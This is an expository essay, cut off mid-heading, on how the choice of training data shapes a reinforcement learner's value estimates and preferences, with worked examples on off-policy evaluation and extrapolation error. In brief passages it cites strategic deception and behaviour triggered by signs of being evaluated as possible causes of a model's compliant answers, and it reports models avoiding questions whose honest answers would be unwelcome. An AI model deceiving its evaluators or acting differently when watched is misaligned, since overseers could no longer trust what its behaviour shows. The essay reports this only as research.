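# How the choice of exploration data shapes which values a learner ends up with

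## The learner, its data and the word "values"

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write that the reward defines what the learner should do and the algorithm determines how. That division leaves out the data, the record of actions and their results that the learner can learn from. Can two learners with the same reward and algorithm but different data end up wanting different things?

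Learners trained on different data can certainly end up doing different things. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) let agents explore without reward, then labelled the recorded steps with the reward for a particular task. Ordinary algorithms trained on these varied data matched or beat algorithms designed for learning from fixed datasets. This result is about skill, though, and a learner that does a task badly may still be aiming at it.

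*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a more direct reason to suspect that data affect a learner's aims. It examines the assumptions behind certain theorems that guarantee a learning algorithm will converge on the best possible behaviour for a given reward. In one such algorithm, value iteration, a huge reward in a remote situation spreads backwards through a table of estimates until the learner heads for it from anywhere, even if the reward is for taking a drug on the other side of the world. Real learners do not work through every possibility like this, and Turner argues that a machine that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. What a reward does to a learner therefore depends on what the learner has tried. Turner also argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a trained agent will probably not care mainly about reward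 itself. That further claim is contested, and Turner grants that some people do value reward for its own sake, but the point about exploration does not depend on it.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

A thermostat example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the vocabulary. The state is the current room temperature, say 65°F, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, for example "heater on below 70, off otherwise". The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and, over many trials, settles on a sensible policy.

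Turning the heater on at 65°F earns nothing at that moment; the reward comes later. Many algorithms therefore learn a value estimate, which is a prediction of the total future reward that follows from an action in a given state. For a policy π, the quantity to predict is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

where *s* is the state, *a* the action, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step and γ is 0.9. The first reward then arrives three steps on, at 68°F, and counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns such an estimate for each action and picks the action with the highest one, which researchers call the greedy action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly.

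### Who chose the actions in the data

The behaviour policy chose the actions in the training data, and the target policy is the one somebody wants to evaluate or learn. If a hospital has records of past treatments and wants to know how well a new treatment rule would work, the doctors' habits are the behaviour policy and the new rule is the target policy.

Levine and colleagues describe three ways a learner can get its data. In online learning, the current policy alternates between acting to gather data and updating on them. Data from the current version of the policy are called on-policy data. In classic off-policy learning, the experience of all earlier versions is stored, and each update draws on the whole store. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed. A behaviour policy, possibly unknown, produced it, and the learner makes no trials of its own until after training. Offline learning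 matters most where trial and error would hurt someone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the examples of patients and students. No simulator imitates them well and one would rather not experiment on them, but their ordinary treatment or teaching leaves a usable log.

An offline learner that is wrong about an action cannot try it and find out, as an online learner can. Murphy (2024) observes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the target policy may call for an action that never occurs in the data for that state, and then nothing in the data predicts the outcome. The theory of coverage makes this precise. Whoever assembled the dataset has in effect already done the exploring. Curation, broadly any deliberate choice of which situations, actions or answers enter the training data, is therefore a decision about what the learner can find out.

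### How language models fit the scheme

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Instruction tuning on sample answers then teaches it to respond to requests instead of just continuing the text. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives preferred answers higher scores. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty during this training discourages drift from a reference policy, usually the model at the start of the stage. According to Lambert, the early recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 instruction examples, 100,000 prompts with comparisons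 and another 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Newer recipes add tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

In the terms used for the thermostat, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the language model is the policy. The answer usually does not affect which prompt comes next, so the problem has a single step.

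### Three things called "values"

Researchers use "values" to mean predictions of reward, a scoring function learned from human judgements, or what a system steadily favours. It is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another. This matters here because a change in data can easily shift a prediction.

**Value estimates** are the easiest to check, because they are forecasts that can be compared with the reward the learner later obtains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) makes this comparison for DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. During training, the researchers regularly averaged the network's estimates over 125,000 steps of play. They then ran the finished policy and added up the discounted reward it obtained. In the six games they plotted, the estimates ended up consistently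 too high, and in some games vastly so. To see whether a change of dataset altered the value estimates, one can compare the estimates for the same states and actions under both datasets. Comparing each set of estimates with the reward obtained would then show which is more accurate.

Some learners have no value estimates to compare. Lambert describes a method for language models, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, that generates several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. No part of the system predicts future reward, but a model trained this way may still favour some things over others.

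**Reward models** can look similar, since they too put out a number. Lambert separates them by the question each answers. For a reward model it is "How good is this whole answer?" and for a value function "How much reward remains from here?" In the usual design, the probability that people prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

so that a lead of one point in the score *r* corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred answer.

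Researchers can find out what a reward model favours by having it score possible replies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier comparison on that prompt used two reward models from the same developer, trained with the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". Over all ten models and the positively worded prompts, the Gemma group's top ten included on average five words about relationships and none about individual achievement, while the Llama group's included 3.67 and 2.33. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) uses a more controlled method, varying the values or the style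 of an answer while holding everything else constant, and finds that reward models favour secular and self-expressive answers. Running either test on two reward models that differ only in their comparison data would show whether the data made a difference.

Such a difference can be credited to curation only if the starting models were also the same. Gemma and Llama were trained on identical preference data, and their scores still diverged because the starting networks differed. Christian and colleagues found this divergence already present in the pretrained models, so pretraining data is a plausible source, though the two models also differ in other ways.

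Unlike a thermostat's reward, which is a rule that somebody wrote down, a language model's reward often comes from a reward model trained on comparisons between responses. A curator who changes those comparisons may therefore change the reward without editing any code. The change affects the language model only once somebody trains it against the new reward model.

When people ask about an AI system's values, they usually mean its lasting dispositions, so reserving the word "values" for these is less confusing. A system's values are what its choices consistently favour, including in situations it was not trained on. This definition leaves open whether the system feels anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses philosophical accounts on which beliefs and desires are simply dispositions to behave, or to behave and think, in certain ways, but one can study the dispositions without accepting those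 accounts.

A model's statements about what it prefers are weak evidence, because *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that stated preferences often diverge from behaviour in both people and language models. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues therefore made 20 language models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The gap between the most and least preferred types of question was typically large enough for the favourite to be chosen 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues think training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, so their origin is unclear.

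Consistent choices in a test do not by themselves show a lasting disposition. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists several possible causes of the same compliant answer, including a stable representation of the relevant value, a habit triggered by signs of being evaluated, and strategic deception. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows formally that observed behaviour is only enough to partly predict what a system will do in a new environment, even if the system is competent and acts optimally. Good evidence that data had changed a system's values would therefore require comparing two models that differ only in their data, using choices that have consequences in situations neither model met in training. The difference in their choices should also survive rewording and some further training. Few experiments meet all of these conditions.

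### Why estimates can change while values do not

A learner that estimates action X at 5 and action Y at 3 still picks X if both estimates rise by 10. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that when all estimates rise uniformly, "the relative action preferences are preserved".

A theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, and that *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates, gives a more interesting case. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and at every step from state *s* to state *s′* add γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward. Along a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the additions come to

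$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each term cancels against the next. Every action in the starting state loses the same amount. If Φ is 4 there, the 5 and the 3 become 1 and −1, and X is still the better choice. The result holds even when Φ is a poor guide to which states are good, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), provided that in tasks of limited length Φ is zero wherever the task ends. The theorem concerns a change of reward, but a change of data that shifted all the estimates in a state equally would leave the choice alone for the same reason.

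Uneven shifts that raise one action's estimate above another's do change what the learner does. In the Atari experiments, scores dropped when the overestimation began, and a corrected algorithm with more accurate estimates played better.

Even when a learner's choice changes, the change may not last. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that in typical set-ups of this kind, the greedy action changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. Two snapshots taken moments apart would show the learner "preferring" different actions in many states. It would be odd to call this a change of values unless the changes persist in one direction.

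### A log of 100 choices

One small example isolates the problem of missing data. A system faces the same situation 100 times, and each time it takes one of three actions. Nothing it does affects the next round, so the value of an action is just its expected reward. The log looks like this:

| Action | Times taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | no record |

The behaviour policy took A nine times in ten, B one time in ten, and C never. The log would be the same whether C's reward was 0 or 1. If the system had tried C once instead of A, the learner would have had a different log to learn from, even with the same reward function and algorithm.

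## Evaluating behaviour the data do not contain

Off-policy evaluation uses a log to estimate how well a policy other than the behaviour policy would do. The log of 100 choices, which has 90 As, 10 Bs and no Cs, gives a good estimate for "always A" and a rough one for "always B". It gives no estimate for "always C", and a larger log from the same behaviour policy would not help.

### Support, coverage and concentrability

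The support of the data is the set of state-action pairs that have a non-zero chance of being recorded. For this log, it contains A and B. A pair can be in the support and still be absent from a particular log. If the behaviour policy took C once in every 1,000 choices, C would be in the support, but about 90% of logs with 100 entries would lack it. Most of the answers a language model could give are likewise in the support but likely to be missing from a particular log.

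Coverage is a matter of degree, and it depends on the target policy. To measure it, one first needs to know where the target policy π spends its time:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr_{\pi}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

This is the share of its time, discounted like the rewards, that π spends taking action *a* in state *s*. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. If *d*^D(*s*,*a*) is the corresponding share in the data, the concentrability coefficient is

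$$C_{\pi} = \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

Jiang and Xie count 0/0 as zero and any other number divided by zero as infinity. With a single situation, the shares are just the action probabilities:

| Target policy | Concentrability coefficient |
|---|---|
| The behaviour policy itself | 1 |
| Always A | 1.1 |
| A or B with equal chance | 5 |
| Always B | 10 |
| A 99% of the time, C 1% | infinite |
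| Always C | infinite |

The data can still narrow down a policy's value when its coefficient is infinite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy that takes C 1% of the time must be worth between 0.495 and 0.505, whatever reward C gives, while "always C" could be worth anything from 0 to 1.

### Two worlds with the same log

The claim that no method can evaluate "always C" has a short proof. Imagine two worlds. A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.7 in both, but C pays 0 in the bad world and 1 in the good world. The probability of a particular log of *n* choices is

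$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_D(a_i)\,P(r_i\mid a_i)$$

where π_D is the behaviour policy. A log that contains C has probability zero in both worlds, because π_D(C) is zero. Any other log involves only A and B, which pay the same in both worlds. Every possible log is therefore exactly as probable in the bad world as in the good one.

An evaluation method turns a log into a verdict, possibly with some randomness of its own. Since the logs have the same distribution in both worlds, so do the verdicts. Let *p* be the chance that the method declares "always C" the best policy. The method is wrong with probability *p* in the bad world and 1 − *p* in the good one. At least one of these is 50% or more, so no method is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. Numerical estimates have the same problem, because any single number is at least 0.5 away from at least one of 0 and 1. The argument holds for every *n*, so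 collecting more choices from the same behaviour policy would not help.

C can be evaluated only with information from outside the log, for example that it is chemically similar to B. Much of the theory of off-policy evaluation concerns how much such information can help.

### Importance sampling

For "always B" one could simply average the rewards of the B records. Importance sampling is a more general method, which also handles policies that mix actions and tasks with many steps. It weights each record by how much more likely the target policy was to produce it than the behaviour policy. The derivation multiplies and divides by the same probability:

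$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) = \sum_a \pi_D(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_D(a)}\,r(a)$$

The left side is the value of the target policy. The right side is the average reward over the behaviour policy's choices, with each reward multiplied by the weight π(*a*)/π_D(*a*), and it can be estimated from logged data. The division is valid only if π_D(*a*) is above zero wherever π(*a*) is.

For "always B", each B record gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each A record a weight of zero. Ten B records with a reward of 0.7 then give an estimate of 10 × 10 × 0.7 / 100 = 0.7. This is exactly right partly because the log happens to contain the expected number of Bs. That number has a standard deviation of 3, and each B record adds 0.07 to the estimate, so the standard error is about 0.21. A log with 14 Bs would give 0.98, even if every B in it had a reward of 0.7. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 100 removes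 this source of noise.

For "always C", all 100 weights are zero. A program that applied the formula anyway would return an estimate of 0 with an apparent standard error of 0, and in the good world that estimate is as wrong as it could be. The evaluator has to check separately whether the data contain the actions the policy would take.

With several steps, the weight applies to a whole trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The probability of a trajectory includes the unknown chances of moving from one state to the next, but these are the same under both policies and cancel. What remains is a product over the *H* steps of the task, a number called the horizon:

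$$w = \frac{\pi(a_0\mid s_0)}{\pi_D(a_0\mid s_0)}\times\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s_1)}{\pi_D(a_1\mid s_1)}\times\dots\times\frac{\pi(a_{H-1}\mid s_{H-1})}{\pi_D(a_{H-1}\mid s_{H-1})}$$

Computing this requires no model of the environment, which is the method's main attraction. But the factors multiply, which can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the target policy always takes the same action in a given state, and the task lasts 20 steps. Each matching action contributes a factor of 2, so a trajectory that matches throughout has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. All others have a weight of zero. With 10,000 recorded trajectories, the chance that any of them matches is about 1%. The estimate will therefore almost always be zero, and when it is not, it will be at least 100 times the return of the matching trajectory.

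Jiang and Xie's general rule is that if no single step's ratio exceeds *C*, the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows like *C* to the power *H*. This growth is not a problem when the two policies are close (with a largest ratio of 1.05, the bound over 20 steps is only 2.7) or when there is only one step. Companies use importance sampling on one-step problems, and Jiang and Xie note that engineers often have such systems make a small share of their choices uniformly at random so that the logs can be used for later evaluations.

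### An inefficient method or missing information?

Importance weights can be huge even when the data are sufficient to evaluate a policy. Jiang and Xie show this with an example that has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, so ten thousand trajectories of 20 steps contain about 100,000 records of each. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these records give the average reward of either action with a standard error of at most 0.0016. The estimated 20-step total for always taking the first action then has a standard error of about 0.03, out of a possible 20. Importance sampling on the same records would almost always return zero.

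The simple average works because every step starts from the same state. More generally, it relies on the Markov property, which means the current state and action determine the chances of what happens next, however the system got there. The concentrability coefficient for "always take the first action" is only 2, which reflects the difficulty much better than a weight of a million.

The same two actions can instead form a branching tree, where each sequence of choices leads to its own state. After 20 steps there are about a million different endings, each with its own reward, and the only way to learn the reward of a particular branch is to follow it. Jiang and Xie point out that no dataset, however well designed, can cover all the policies in such a tree with a small coefficient.

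Whether a problem resembles the single state or the tree depends partly on what the log records. If the log omits something that affects the outcome, such as a symptom the doctor noticed but did not write down, the recorded state no longer has the Markov property. One remedy is to treat the entire history as the state. But histories rarely repeat, and Jiang and Xie note that the concentrability coefficient then becomes the importance weight again.

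### Why covering the features is not enough

Tasks of practical interest have far too many states to record each one, so evaluation methods generalise. They describe a state-action pair by a list of *d* numbers, its features φ(*s*,*a*), and often assume that the value is a weighted sum of these, with unknown weights θ:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

The two-worlds argument can fail under this assumption, which researchers call linear realizability. Suppose A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.71, 0.71). The first weight equals A's reward, 0.5, and the second equals B's, 0.7. C's reward must then be 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.7, or about 0.85. The data determine this value although nobody has tried C, because A and B cover both of its features. Neither the bad world nor the good world satisfies the assumption.

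This works well for one-step problems, but Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that it can fail for longer ones. They assume that the value function is exactly linear for every policy, not just for the target, and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as is mathematically possible. Even then, there are environments in which any method needs on the order of (*d*/2)^*H* records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. Older counterexamples had shown only that particular algorithms fail.

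The trouble comes from magnified errors, as in the example of A, B and C. If the estimates for A and B are both 0.1 too high, the estimate for C is 0.14 too high, because the error is multiplied by 0.71 + 0.71, or about √2. Magnifying an error once does little harm, but Wang and colleagues built a world in which it happens at every step.

With four features, each level has two ordinary states and one special state, whose features are a combination like C's. The data contain both actions in the ordinary states but nothing that starts from a special state. The target policy starts in a special state and stays in special states at every level. Ordinary states give no reward until the last level, where the reward is +1 or −1 at random with an average of *r*₀. Because values are linear, a special state is worth √2 times as much as the same level's ordinary states under one of the two actions,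 and this factor multiplies from level to level. Over 20 levels, the value of the target policy is 2¹⁰ × *r*₀.

Let *r*₀ be either 0 or 2⁻¹⁰, which is about 0.001. The policy is then worth either 0 or 1. The evaluator can observe this difference only through the probability that the last-level reward is +1, which is either 50% or 50.05%. Distinguishing these probabilities takes on the order of a million observations of that reward, so the data contain information about the policy's value, but extracting it is impractical. If the evaluator can run the policy, a number of samples that grows only polynomially is enough.

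Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, clarified what the data do have to cover in linear problems. They assume only that the target policy's own value function is linear, and they analyse a standard algorithm, LSTDQ, which solves for the weights θ directly. Let *B* be the matrix that best predicts the next step's features from the current ones, and let φ₀ be the average features at the start. Running this approximate model forward gives a discounted total of predicted features, and the coverage number measures that total against the data:

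$$\mu = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}B^{t}\phi_0, \qquad C_{\phi}^{\pi} = \mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Here Σ is the average of φφ^⊤ over the data, which measures how strongly the data represent each feature direction. The sum must converge, though Amortila and colleagues also give a formula that does not require convergence. When every state-action pair has its own feature, *C* becomes an average version of the concentrability coefficient. For the policy that picks A or B with equal chance, *C* is 2.8, compared with a worst-case ratio of 5.

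The data therefore need to cover where the *approximate* model predicts the policy will go, which can differ from where it really goes. In Wang and colleagues' construction, a special state really leads to another special state, whose feature vector has length 1. The best linear model, fitted only to ordinary states, instead predicts a vector √2 times as long, then one √2 times as long as that, and so on. Earlier work defined coverage differently for different settings, and Amortila and colleagues show that their number reproduces the main definitions as special cases.

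### Covering every reachable state is not enough either

The target policy in Wang and colleagues' example has an infinite concentrability coefficient, so the difficulty could come from important states missing from the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that evaluation can be hard even with good coverage. In its examples, the coefficient is at most 16 for every policy at every step, and the evaluator knows that the true value function is one of two candidates. Any method still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

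The only real decision in their world is between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one. The risky action leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, and then to either a reward of 1 or nothing. The other intermediate states are decoys that no policy can reach. Each decoy leads either to nothing or to a further state, Z. The data sample all intermediate states evenly and don't label which ones are decoys.

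| | Risky action worse | Risky action better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the prize from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from a decoy | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of all sampled states leading to the prize | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of all sampled states leading to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The last two rows are the same in both worlds, so overall frequencies can't distinguish the worlds. The reward at Z would distinguish them, but the data don't include it. The coefficient is still finite because no policy can reach Z. An evaluator would have to see the same intermediate states repeatedly to work out which are decoys, and that hardly ever happens when there are enough states.

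The extra data cause the problem here, because without the decoys the evaluator could estimate the chance of the prize directly from the data. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage, and it contradicts the common intuition that more varied data can only help. A learner free to choose its own actions could ignore the decoys, try the risky action a few times and count the prizes.

The bound is fairly weak, since for a billion states the proof guarantees poor results only below about 50 records. The bound matters more when states are images or texts, whose number has no practical limit. Unreachable states are also a little artificial, so Foster and colleagues proved a second theorem for data that real policies could have produced. In that setting, the number of records needed either grows with the number of states or is exponential in the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon.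 Both theorems concern records of separate steps, and the paper left open whether records of whole trajectories would help.

### Are these only worst cases?

The two lower bounds show that every method fails in some world, not that it fails in a typical one. A practitioner could therefore fairly object that real hospitals and warehouses do not resemble these constructions, but anyone relying on this objection has to say what makes the real problem easier. The objection does not apply to the argument about C, which needs no contrived example.

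Several conditions are known to be enough. The most widely used is completeness, which requires that, for any function the method can represent, the reward plus that function's expected value one step later under the target policy is also a function the method can represent. In *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, Duan and Wang (2020) found that the error of linear methods under a condition of this kind grows roughly with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially. For 20 steps, that is a factor of 400 rather than a million. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound, so no other method can do much better under the same condition.

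A small shift between the data and the target policy is also a sufficient condition. Wang and colleagues show that if the data cover the features one step ahead to within a factor *C_h* at each step, the bound on the squared error grows with the product of these factors. According to Foster and colleagues, bounded concentrability and a correct set of candidate value functions are enough when transitions are deterministic.

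The evaluator can largely check the condition on the shift using the same log. The log records the state that followed each action, so one can compute the features the target policy would meet there and compare them with the features in the data. On the construction of Wang and colleagues, this check would reveal the problem, since with four features the factor is at least 2 at every level. Amortila and colleagues prove an error bound that uses a version of their coverage number computed from the data, and Duan and Wang give a computable confidence bound. But these bounds are valid only if the assumption about the value function is true.

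That assumption is much harder to check. A natural test of whether a candidate value function *f* is consistent from one step to the next is to average the squared gap between *f*(*s*,*a*) and *r* + γ*f*(*s*′,*a*′), where *a*′ is the target policy's next action. Jiang and Xie explain why this test fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a state leads with equal chance to a win worth 1 or a loss worth 0, with no discounting. The correct value of the state is 0.5, but the gap is 0.5 whichever outcome follows, so the average squared gap is 0.25. A candidate that assigns 0.5 to everything, including wins and losses, has no gap at this state and a squared gap of 0.25 at the win and the loss. If 90% of the records start from this state and 5% each from the win and the loss, the correct function scores 0.225 and the wrong one gets a better score of 0.025. More records do not change these averages.

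One solution is to observe two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state. A simulator can provide them, and so can a log in which states recur, but in a large state space almost every state appears only once. Other solutions make a further assumption of the same kind, that a second set of functions is rich enough to represent the one-step predictions. Using a larger neural network does not guarantee completeness, because a set of functions that satisfies it can stop doing so when more functions are added. Jiang and Xie describe a method that can choose between two candidates without completeness, but it needs a stronger form of coverage than the ordinary coefficient.

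Even a perfect test on the recorded state-action pairs would not show whether an assumption holds outside them. In the world Wang and colleagues construct, completeness fails only at the special states, and the evaluator has records only for the ordinary ones. At those ordinary states, there are exactly as many features as state-action pairs, so a linear function can match any values and completeness appears to hold. Similarly, the records can't confirm the prediction that C's reward is 0.85, because two weights will always fit the rewards of A and B exactly, whether or not the rule holds for C. If C's reward is fixed, trying C once would be enough to check the prediction.

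## Wrong estimates for untried actions

An evaluator who notices that a log lacks action C can decline to judge it, but a learner usually can't, because a neural network trained on the log of 100 choices outputs a value for every action, including C. Suppose the network learns 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, and its output for C happens to be 0.9. C is now the greedy action, although nothing in the log supports its value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this problem extrapolation error, meaning a wrong value estimate for an action that is missing or rare in the data.

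If C's true reward is 0, an online learner's overestimate soon leads it to try C. It gets nothing, lowers its estimate and goes back to B. An offline learner keeps training on the same 100 records, none of which contradicts the 0.9, so it chooses C in every round it plays and gets 0.7 less each time than B would have given. If C's true reward is 1, the same estimate leads to the best possible policy, but only by luck.

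### How one bad guess spreads

In a task with several steps, the error also affects earlier states. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where *r* is the recorded reward and *s*′ the recorded next state. These two come from the data, but the maximum runs over all actions, tried or not. Suppose an earlier state offers a choice between stopping, which pays 0.7 at once, and continuing, which pays nothing but leads to the choice among A, B and C. If C pays 0 and γ is 0.9, continuing is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the learner should stop. But the target uses the guess for C and comes to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The learner therefore continues, picks C and gets nothing. The log could contain thousands of records of "continue" and the estimate for it would still be wrong.

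Wrong estimates can also keep growing. Suppose B leads back to the same situation, so that taking B forever is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. The estimates for B and C come from the same network, so raising one tends to raise the other. If the estimate for C stays 20% above the estimate for B, each update multiplies B's estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and adds 0.7. B's estimate then grows without limit, which researchers call divergence.

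A guess about an untried action could as easily be too low as too high, but taking the maximum selects the high ones. If ten untried actions are all worth 0.5, and the errors in the guesses are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest guess averages about 0.81, more than B's 0.7. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in offline learning, where maximisation selects the optimistic error and the updates then spread it to other estimates.

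Neural networks also tend to err in a particular direction. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) points out that common networks extrapolate in a straight line beyond the data, so estimates that are rising at the edge of the data keep rising. In four datasets from simulated robots, the recorded actions averaged 62% to 84% of the largest possible size, while the actions that the trained networks scored highest averaged 95% to 99%. The data could not show whether such extreme actions were good.

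*SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimates as the main problem for offline methods. According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the dominant response is to treat uncertain actions pessimistically.

### Learning from another agent's data

Q-learning can in principle use data from any source, because its update does not depend on how the recorded actions were chosen, but the well-known systems mostly learned from their own recent behaviour. Fujimoto and colleagues tested what happens when a learner lacks such data. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions.

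The data came from three setups, each with a million steps. First, an agent learned the task with a lot of random noise in its actions, and a new agent then trained on the complete record. Second, two agents trained at the same time on the same data, but only one of them acted. Third, an agent that had already mastered the task supplied demonstrations.

In all three set-ups, the agent that learned without acting did much worse than the one that produced the data. The second result is the most surprising because the gap appeared in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm on the same records. With expert data, the learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have, because it overestimated their value. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task.

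To test this explanation, Fujimoto and colleagues built an algorithm that considers only actions similar to the recorded ones. On the same datasets, it matched or beat the policy that had produced the data, and its value estimates stayed stable. This is good evidence that unfamiliar actions caused the failure. The problem also extends beyond robots with continuous movements. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) showed that existing algorithms trained on Atari data from a single policy did worse than that policy.

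### Two networks on one stream of data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) turned the side-by-side experiment into a method for finding the cause. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

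In the machine version, an active and a passive network have the same design and train on identical batches of data in the same order. They differ only in their random starting weights. The active network generates the data by playing the game. The passive one plays only when researchers test it, and it doesn't train on those test games. Ostrovski and colleagues ran such pairs on 57 Atari games and found that the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one.

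The two networks gave similar estimates for the actions the active network usually took, but less similar estimates for the others. After 100 million steps, their greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. The gap in scores shows that some of this disagreement matters, but some is probably harmless, since several moves are often about equally good and greedy actions change a lot during ordinary training. In about 12 of the games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some actions, and the overestimation grew as training went on.

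One obvious possible cause is that the network copies errors from later states to earlier ones. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on targets computed by the active network, so that both learned from the same numbers. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but its scores improved only slightly in all but the easiest games. Copying therefore makes the errors larger, but the passive network fails even without it.

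Other changes to the set-up point to gaps in the data and to how the network fills them:

| Change | Effect on the passive network |
|---|---|
| The active network takes more random actions | Does substantially better relative to the active network |
| The game itself sometimes repeats the previous action | Little difference |
| The passive network can draw on a larger store of past data | Falls behind more slowly, but still falls behind |
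| The passive network trains more on the same data | Does worse |
| The passive network trains only its last layer and shares the rest | Does as well as the active network |

Randomness seems to help only if it adds otherwise neglected actions to the data. A game that randomly repeats the previous action does not do this. The last row suggests that much of the harm comes from how the passive network learns to group states when the data don't constrain it.

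A different experiment ruled out random starting weights as an explanation. Ostrovski and colleagues trained a network, copied it and froze the original, which kept playing while the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy therefore began with a good policy and data from that same policy, but its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the copy learned only to predict the returns in the data, without taking a maximum over actions or using one state's estimate to update another's. The copy predicted returns well for the frozen network's usual actions but poorly for unusual ones, and occasional overestimates were enough to ruin the policy.

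Finally, both networks played, and the second learned from a mixture of both networks' experience. The second network's disadvantage shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the mixture was its own data, and disappeared when half was.

These errors are mainly failures of skill. A few trials would end a learner's habit of always picking C, whereas a lasting preference for C should survive some further training. The tandem experiment also suggests that leaving actions out of the data is an unreliable way to instil a particular preference, because its two networks chose differently in most states despite having the same reward and data. A curator could make more use of errors that have a predictable direction, such as the drift towards extreme actions.

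### Newer learners have the same problem

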